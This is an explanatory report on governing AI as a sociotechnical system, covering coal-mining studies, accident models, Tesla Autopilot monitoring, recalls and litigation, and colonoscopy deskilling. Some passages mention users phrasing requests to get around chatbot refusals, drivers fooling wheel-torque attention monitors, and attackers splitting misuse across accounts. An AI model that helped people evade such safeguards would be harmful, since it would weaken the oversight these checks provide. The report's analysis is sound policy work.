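# Governing AI together with its users: adaptation, misuse and feedback loops in deployed systems

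## The model, its users and its setting as one system

AI reaches most people as part of a product. A developer trains a model, a deployer builds it into a chatbot, a car or a program that ranks job applicants, and users then use that product. One company can be both developer and deployer. The product's effects depend on the developer, the deployer and the users. The same language model can help a nurse write a discharge letter and a fraudster write a fake invoice. The nurse's behavior may also change over time, from reading the model's drafts closely in the first month to hardly reading them by the sixth.

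Researchers use the term "sociotechnical system" for a technology together with the people, rules and organisations that determine what it does in practice. Governing AI as a sociotechnical system means testing the model before release, then monitoring and steering the whole system afterwards. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much weight each part deserves. Their disagreement draws on two older bodies of work, one on coal mining and one on engineering accidents.

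### Where the word comes from

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations, began field work in Britain's recently nationalised coal industry. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that productivity was not rising in step with mechanisation, that men were leaving for factory jobs, and that absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

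Mechanisation changed how coal miners worked together. Before it, small groups were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. The "longwall" method put far more men on one long face, gave each man a single task and left the coordination to supervisors. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, examined how this method had affected work groups. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men in a new seam had returned to the old arrangement, using newer equipment. Their groups swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Absence was low, accidents were few and output was high. Trist proposed treating a workplace as a "socio-technical system", whose results depend on how well the people and the equipment fit each other.

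Trist, Higgin and colleagues later quantified the idea in *Alternative Work Organizations* by comparing two longwall units in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. In one unit, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. In the other, 41 men formed one team, rotated through the jobs and split the pay equally.

Because the groups were paid separately, cuttermen, who earned by the yard, left coal behind for the fillers to dig out, and fillers set roof supports without much thought for the men who would have to move them. The divided unit spent 32% of its time at the face on work outside the main production cycle, and 25 of those 32 percentage points were work that one group had made for another. In the single team the figure was 0.5%.

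| | Fourteen groups | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Absence, share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Production cycles behind schedule | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks of running without a lost cycle | 12 | 65 |
| Output, share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The last row needs careful reading. The single team's raw output was 5.3 tons per man-shift against 3.5 for the other unit, but it had thicker coal and better haulage, so the researchers measured each unit against an estimate of what its own conditions allowed. They also warn that one pair of coal faces can show the direction of the effect but not its size. The men in the single team had also chosen one another, which may account for part of the gap.

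The managers had recommended the divided unit to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation, and at first they did not believe that the team's organisation was at fault. They could not have found the cause by inspecting the cutting machines, because both units had the same ones.

In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf apply the idea to AI. They present it as a complement to technical analysis, which is still needed to check whether the code works. They also conclude that developers remain partly responsible for a system after deploying it.

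### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, who works on aeronautics and safety at MIT, came to a similar view by studying accidents. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* argues that accidents can happen even when no part fails, although engineers have often assumed that reliable parts make a system safe. One of its examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and gave off spurious signals, which was expected. Following its requirements, the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as intended, but the spacecraft crashed because its designers had overlooked how the legs would affect the software.

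The interacting parts can also be people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, trying to keep to schedule, had gone to the wheelhouse before the ship left its moorings, as was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividers to hold back water. A sister ship had once sailed with its doors open and arrived without incident, so the doors alone do not explain the disaster. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that someone has to control it at that level.

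*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) and Leveson's later work describe a system as a hierarchy of control. Each level acts on the one below it, through a law, an order or a design change, and receives feedback about what happens there. Leveson named the model STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In this model, an accident means that some level failed to enforce a limit that safety required, perhaps because it acted wrongly or late, or because it lacked feedback about what was happening. The ferry's captain had the authority to hold the ship in port but lacked the feedback that would have made him use it. A developer that can update a chatbot at will but doesn't know how people use it is in much the same position.

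Systems can also drift into danger without anyone deciding that they should. Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, managers under pressure to cut costs had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce. A worker then left a slip disk out of a pipe-washing operation, but Leveson argues that some other small error would eventually have set off an accident anyway. An investigator who looked only at the worker's mistake would have missed the management decisions that made the plant dangerous.

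It is still unsettled how well the method suits AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses it, together with registers that describe algorithms in use, to map who controls what. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness will carry over to AI systems, and records a disagreement over whether extra controls reduce risk or add to it by making a system more complex. It is also harder to write down in advance the limits that somebody should enforce for a general-purpose chatbot, which users can give any job they think of, than for the lander, which had one job and a written specification.

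### Adaptation, misuse and feedback

After release, people change what a system does in three main ways.

User adaptation is a change in what people do, check, know or want as a result of using a system. For example, a writer who gets a spelling checker stops proofreading for spelling, and so misses errors the checker doesn't catch, such as "form" in place of "from".

Misuse means using a system to cause harm or in a way that goes against its stated purpose. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay as homework is misusing the chatbot, though without malice. Misuse is foreseeable when a deployer could reasonably have expected it. A company that offers the public a chatbot that can write essays can reasonably expect some students to hand them in as homework.

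A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs change people or data, and those changes then affect the system or its later outputs. For example, a video service puts a clip at the top of the page, people watch it because it is at the top, and the service treats the views as a sign of their taste and recommends more of the same. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which a model's outputs shape human decisions, the decisions reshape data and incentives, and a design choice that looked small can grow into a lasting shift in behaviour. A closely related concept is performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

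Adaptation, misuse and feedback loops can each contribute to the others. Suppose people get used to a chatbot's summaries and stop opening the source pages. Misuse then becomes more profitable, because the seller of a useless supplement can plant pages praising it for the chatbot to summarise, knowing that few readers will look at them. Some readers repeat the claim on their own websites. A developer trains the next model on those websites, and the new model repeats the claim to people who have lost the habit of checking. The company's response to misuse can also affect how people use the chatbot. If the company makes refusals stricter, honest users learn to phrase their requests to get around them, and these workarounds begin to look like attacks in the company's logs.

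### How a better model can let more errors through

Some invented numbers show why the model's own record is not enough. Model A errs in 10% of its answers. Its users know this and catch 90% of the errors. Model B errs in only 4%, but its users have come to trust it and catch only half. The share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that users miss:

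- Model A: 10% × 10% = 1%
- Model B: 4% × 50% = 2%

In a thousand answers, model A makes 100 errors, and its users miss 10 of them. Model B makes only 40, but its users check its answers less carefully and miss 20. A test of the models alone would correctly rank B first, yet people who rely on B act on twice as many wrong answers. This decline in checking is called automation complacency.

Users of B could check its outputs somewhat less carefully and still let through fewer errors than users of A. A's error rate is two and a half times B's, so B remains the safer choice until the share of errors its users miss rises from 10% to 25%. If they stopped checking entirely, 4% of B's outputs would contain uncaught errors.

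A feedback loop can carry the damage into the next model. Suppose the developer trains that model on answers that users accepted. Users of A accept 910 answers in a thousand (the 900 correct ones and 10 errors), of which about 1.1% are wrong. Users of B accept 980, of which about 2% are wrong, so B's training data contains a larger share of errors even though B is the better model.

The example rests on several assumptions, some of which favour A. It treats every error as equally harmful. It leaves out the labour of checking, although catching 90 errors takes time that B's users spend on something else. It assumes that users never "correct" an answer that was right. It also holds the number and kind of questions fixed, whereas people may bring more questions, and riskier ones, to a model they trust, which would count against B. The catch rate might also fall without any complacency, because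 the errors that remain in a better model are harder to spot. The most important assumption is the fall from 90% to 50%. Researchers have to measure how far people's checking declines in practice for each product.

### Where should governance act?

A regulator who looked only at models would approve B ahead of A. How serious a problem this is depends on where the main risks lie, and the two camps disagree about that.

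Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave one camp its slogan with their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their leading example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures the reader to a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email reads like an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click. The harmful content is in the linked page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Homework raises the same problem, because nothing in an essay question shows whether a teacher assigned it.

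Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attackers use the output, with tools such as email scanners and blacklists of harmful links. They would have testers warn of new abilities early instead of certifying models as safe. One exception is AI-made sexual images of children, which they consider harmful whatever anyone does with them, so they think developers should train models to refuse such requests. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it because a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture agreed. They still think refusing to produce any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, but would not say the same of refusing to write any emails.

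*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) applies similar reasoning to testing and proposes three layers of evaluation. Capability evaluation examines the technical system by itself, human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on institutions, the economy and society. A capability test can show that a model tends to produce falsehoods, but not whether readers believe them. In the example above, the 4% and 10% are capability results, while finding the 1% and 2% requires studying the users.

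Alicia Solow-Niederman of George Washington University makes the legal version of the argument in *The Supply Chain is a Circle*, an essay that Solove recommends in *Privacy, AI, and Tech Works Worth Your Attention*. Lawyers tend to trace responsibility along a supply chain of the many companies that help to make an AI system. Solow-Niederman objects that what users do with the product feeds back into it, and that rules that stop at the producers leave users to bear the harm.

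In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) examines the institutions that deploy AI, asking what their incentives reward, whether they are equipped to manage the risks, whether people can contest their decisions, and whether anyone watches for new harms. One of Terren's examples, a hiring tool that marked down applicants who had attended women's colleges, supports this focus on institutions less well than it seems to. Terren blames past hiring decisions and weak oversight instead of a technical failure, but testing the model by itself with matched applications could have found the bias before any employer used it.

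The other camp starts from the fact that only a handful of companies build the most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which discusses making developers present a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, sets out the practical advantages: enforcement costs the regulator less, reviews can be faster and more thorough, and few firms carry the burden. Developers also know more about their models than anyone else, and know it earlier. Some of that knowledge is tacit and would be hard to pass on even if they were required to share it.

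*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that regulation should start at the development stage, because a model can leak or be stolen before anyone deploys it. The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. The developer cannot suspend a user's account or read the logs when the model runs on someone else's computer.

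Some abilities look dangerous in almost any setting. Very few people have a legitimate need for step-by-step help making a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

Licensing had prominent support early on. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes Senate testimony in its favour from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. *Frontier AI Regulation* was more cautious: it reserved licences for the highest-risk activities and said they might overburden the developers of 2023.

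Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the point about pathogens. The information was already on the internet, they wrote, and the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most questions an attacker would ask are ordinary questions about biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering. They want regulators to assess marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and other tools. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and substantial for intimate images made without consent. The first judgment describes the models of early 2024 and would have to be redone, because models have since become far better at finding vulnerabilities. In the abstract of a 2026 talk that the Future of Privacy Forum published, Narayanan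 argues that restrictive measures are hard to enforce, create single points of failure and concentrate the market, and that governments should gather evidence by monitoring failures in real use.

The developers-first camp can reply that downstream defences are sometimes poor and sometimes missing. Email filters took a couple of decades to become good, and no such filter exists for a biological virus. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". Their argument that models lack the context to detect misuse has also lost some force as products have changed. A chatbot asked to draft one email lacks the information to identify fraud, but an AI agent that also builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has that information, and its developer can train it to stop. The argument still applies when a careful attacker splits the job among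 several accounts or models.

Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. That seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor, given the exceptions they allow, are closer to this position than their title suggests. Where a safeguard belongs depends largely on whether the model has the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and on whether anyone can still step in after the model has responded. With homework, the model lacks that information, but a teacher can step in. With a pandemic pathogen, stepping in later may be hopeless, which is a strong reason to act early even if that means refusing some honest biologists. Complacency is a different kind of problem, because a developer can make errors rarer or easier to see,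 but the share that gets caught depends on the users and can't be determined from the model's weights.

Once a system is in use, companies and governments have a fairly short list of tools for finding out what it is doing and for changing it:

- product design, in which the deployer changes what the product offers, warns about or refuses
- access limits on who may use a feature, and how much
- account enforcement, in which the provider suspends people who break its rules
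- usage analysis, the study of real conversations in aggregate, usually by automated classifiers that keep individual text from human readers
- audits, in which someone examines the system and the company's records against a standard
- incident reports, in which companies tell a regulator or the public about harms and failures, sometimes because the law requires it
- recalls, in which a company withdraws or repairs a product that people already use
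- liability, which makes a company or a user pay for harm, though Narayanan and Kapoor note that nobody yet has a good account of how to divide it when the harm comes from misuse

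## Driver assistance: how drivers change when the car steers

The example of models A and B used invented catch rates. Driving is one of the few fields where researchers have measured something close to real catch rates, because cars log what the machine and the driver each do, and someone usually investigates when a missed error causes a death. Tesla's Autopilot has an unusually full public record, including a month-long study of its drivers, a federal investigation, a recall and a jury trial.

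Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car centered in its lane. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses, classes Autopilot as Level 2 automation. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road, take over when the system makes a mistake and remain responsible for what happens. Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, also responds to traffic signals and changes lanes, but the driver has the same duties.

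### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

Someone steering by hand has to look at the road, or the car soon leaves its lane. With Autosteer on, a driver can usually spend five seconds reading a text message without anything going wrong. Each time this happens, the driver learns that looking away is safe, and the more reliable the system is, the longer the driver goes without evidence to the contrary. When the system does fail, it may give no warning. A driver who has stopped paying attention must then spot the hazard, realise that the car is not reacting to it, and act. At 60 miles per hour, the car travels 88 feet for each second this takes. The driver still knows how to brake, so the problem is complacency rather than deskilling.

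Boredom makes drivers' inattention worse. Carmakers design driver assistance mainly for motorways, which are already the easiest roads to drive on, and drivers with too little to do look for something else to do.

CleanTechnica's *IIHS* (2020) describes an early study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body that US insurers fund. Ten volunteers had adaptive cruise control only, and another ten had a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system also kept it in lane. At first, both groups paid equal attention to the road. After a month, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

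IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports a similar result from a later month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Drivers were much more likely to check a phone, eat or do something else that occupied their eyes and hands when Pilot Assist was on. One of the three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. Some of the difference may come from the roads, since people choose when to switch the system on and probably do so where looking away feels safest. But that would not explain why some drivers became more distracted as the weeks passed.

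### A month with Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. After an hour and a half of training, each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Cameras recorded the driver, the screen and the road over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

These cars monitored drivers' attention by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensors detected none for a while, the central screen showed an icon and a line of text with a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the car beeped within 15 seconds. If the driver still did nothing, the beeps intensified, the car slowed down, and Autosteer became unavailable for the rest of the trip. The drivers set off 3,858 of these reminders, and 98% ended at the first stage, before any beep.

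| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers learned the timing of the warnings. They looked away more often but for shorter spells, and responded before the beeping began, so a count of escalated warnings alone would make them seem more careful. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Glances away from the road and the screen rose by 9 points, and so did time spent on phones, food and other things unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended than in the first week. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, commented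 that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this is what paying attention means.

The reminder appeared on the central screen, which drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it. Because the sensors measured turning force, not touch, about half of these reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers could also satisfy the system without using their hands, and in 126 cases they nudged the wheel with a knee or another body part.

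Mueller and colleagues are more hopeful about the lockouts, which they think deter persistent misuse. The evidence is thin, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. But it at least shows that drivers respond to a safeguard's rewards and penalties, so a better safeguard could improve their habits. The researchers suggest reminders that start earlier, escalate faster and depend on how often each driver has needed them.

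The sample was small, 12 of the 14 drivers were men, and all 14 were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot. The researchers analysed only the seconds around each reminder, and for about a third of first-stage reminders they could not tell where the driver was looking. They did not assess whether the inattention led to harm. Earlier research on ordinary driving links longer glances away from the road to more crashes, and the researchers think the same probably holds with Autopilot on. That inference is reasonable, but testing it would require crash records.

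### What the crash reports showed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, made those records easier to get in June 2021, when its Standing General Order required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance system had been running within 30 seconds of the impact. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies more time to report. For Level 2 systems, it also stopped requiring reports of crashes that had qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, so counts from before and after the change are not comparable.

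A company can report only the crashes it knows about. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a memo that closed its Autopilot investigation, says that Tesla's cars mostly notify the company of a crash only if an airbag or a similar device has fired. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes. Tesla's crash count may therefore look high partly because the company learns of more crashes, although NHTSA concluded that this did not fully explain the difference. Investigators relied more on the circumstances of each crash than on the totals.

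NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles (Fortune, 2024). It had reviewed 956 crashes when it closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, including 510 from the reporting order. It set aside 377 of the 956 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, the crash was unrelated to Autopilot, or the evidence was inconclusive.

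In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
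| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of the cases, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on drivers' reactions, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

NHTSA also found that these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. The monitoring worked as designed, but it measured force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without watching the road.

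In 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched Autosteer off without realising it, by moving the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the car crashed within five seconds. In the other companies' systems that NHTSA tested, lane-keeping paused when the driver steered and resumed afterwards. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use in so many places, and criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

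This is good evidence that supervision repeatedly failed in the same way. It does not establish that Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents, because crash records leave out the crashes that the system or an alert driver avoided.

### Recalling two million cars by software

After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla on US roads. Tesla acknowledged in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It sent the cars a software update meant to make the controls more prominent and reduce confusion about which functions were on. The update also added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways and, as Teslarati reports, eventual suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

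This was a very effective way to deliver the repair. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied, or 98.8%. But that figure counts installations and doesn't measure whether people changed how they behaved with the software, which was where the defect lay.

Within months of the recall, on the day it closed its investigation, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update and preliminary results from the agency's own tests. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner switched it on, and the driver could easily switch it off again. Tesla had also sent out further updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same problems. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune that he struggled to believe much analysis lay behind the remedy.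 Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show whether the update helped, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The optional switch is the more serious objection, because the drivers who most need a restriction are the most likely to turn it off.

No closing report from that inquiry appears to be public. NHTSA is now also investigating Full Self-Driving. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that reports under the reporting order prompted the agency to open an inquiry in October 2024. NHTSA stepped up that inquiry in March 2026 to cover 3.2 million cars. It had opened another in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

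Driver inattention has also persisted. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's face. The videos can't show how common sleeping is, but they show that it was still possible nearly three years after the recall.

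### Does Autopilot make driving safer overall?

Tesla has long argued that Autopilot makes driving safer, citing its own figures for miles driven per crash with Autopilot on and off. The comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because people use Autopilot on different roads from the ones they drive by hand.

Some invented numbers show how large the problem can be. Suppose that cars crash once per five million miles on motorways and once per million miles on other roads, and that Autopilot makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, there will be 0.28 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 0.76 without it. Autopilot would appear to cut crashes by almost two-thirds, when the whole difference comes from the types of road driven.

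The definition of a crash also affects the comparison. Tesla typically counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys. Comparing that count with all police-recorded crashes would make Teslas look more than five times safer than other cars even if they crashed equally often. A fair test would compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same stretches of road, with the system on and off. It would also need crash data without the gaps in Tesla's. Because of those gaps, NHTSA considers the true crash rate with Autopilot on uncertain.

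Tesla could still be right that the system helps on balance. Even then, the crashes NHTSA described would be worth preventing, because better monitoring could reduce them without removing the assistance.

### Benavides v. Tesla: dividing the fault

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S home on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's limit on that road was 45 miles per hour, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62. He dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

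McGee admitted that the junction had been visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee of them or brake.

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the car was not defective, that McGee alone caused the crash and that the company had given extensive warnings. The record lends support to this defence. Each time a driver engaged Autosteer, a message said to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". McGee testified to having understood that watching for stop signs was the driver's job, and one of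 the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot. McGee had also overridden part of the system by pressing the accelerator, although the two sides disputed which part. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that, in another fatal crash, in Texas, federal investigators found that a Tesla driver had overridden Autopilot by flooring the accelerator.

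However, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of owning the car. After a strikeout, McGee usually pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. There had already been one strikeout on the final trip, and one more chime would have triggered another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company neither retrained McGee nor significantly restricted the feature. Unlike the ferry captain, who didn't know that the doors were open, Tesla had both the information and the means to act on it. Its advertising had also undermined its warnings. One commercial, which McGee may never have seen, said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

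In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded $59 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

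Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed (Insurance Journal, 2026). The appeal was still pending in July, when several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) responds to the plaintiffs' claim that the car should have had three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber argues that none of these was standard in 2019, that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions, and that large awards will discourage carmakers from adding safety technology.

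The point about braking is fair, but it is a much weaker objection to limiting where drivers can use Autopilot, since Tesla already told them in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways. The same is true of a longer suspension for a driver with 23 strikeouts, which would have needed no new sensor.

Other supporters focus on the punitive award. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects to punishing a company when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the whole judgment thrown out or, failing that, punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $127 million.

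If the verdict stands, a maker can owe damages for misuse it could foresee, even when the user knew better and was mostly to blame. But a lawsuit is a slow means of oversight. The jury decided more than six years after the crash and about 20 months after the recall. A lawsuit also depends on evidence that the company holds. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla had denied to the plaintiffs that certain crash data existed. An outside researcher later retrieved the data, and the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations.

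### Cars with nobody to supervise them

A driverless car has no driver to become complacent, so a regulator has to control the risk another way. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, then dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise then paused its driverless operations nationwide. The suspension did not cover Waymo, a rival, which continued to carry passengers.

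The company needed a permit to run the cars, so California could take them off the road without persuading passengers to pay more attention. Such a permit also specifies where the cars may drive. Tesla's manual also limited where drivers should use Autopilot, but in 2019 the software relied on drivers to observe that limit, and it let McGee engage Autopilot on a county road outside it.

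## Doctors and students whose skills change when AI helps

Deskilling happens when people let a system do some of their work and lose the ability to do it themselves. It differs from inattention, because a driver who has stopped watching the road still knows how to drive. Deskilling is easy to miss because it shows only when people work without the system. Students who let a chatbot do their exercises may never acquire the skill.

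### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Detection software analyses the camera's video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate by 20%, mainly by picking up very small growths.

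Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use AI software during colonoscopies perform without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology). Four Polish centres installed the software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

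The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4%. At those rates, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small.

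The later patients were also slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they only grouped ages into over and under 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

Workload is a bigger worry. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or a trend over time might explain the fall.

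The examinations done with AI are also awkward for the deskilling account. Their detection rate was 25.3%, above the 22.4% without AI in the same months but below the 28.4% before anyone had the software. The difference from the earlier period was not statistically significant after adjustment, but the rate should have risen if the software gave its usual boost. Busier doctors or different patients would lower the rates both with and without AI. So would deskilling, if it was bad enough to show even with the software on. Budzyń and colleagues favour the deskilling explanation and conclude that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because the doctors in their comparison groups had also been using AI and may have become worse without it.

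Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and it would be surprising if they lost their ability to spot adenomas in three months. The researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. That would be more like the drivers' complacency, and probably easier to reverse.

### Attempts to find the same effect

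The closest thing to a replication appeared in June 2026, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Across the three phases, this share was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for less experienced ones. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

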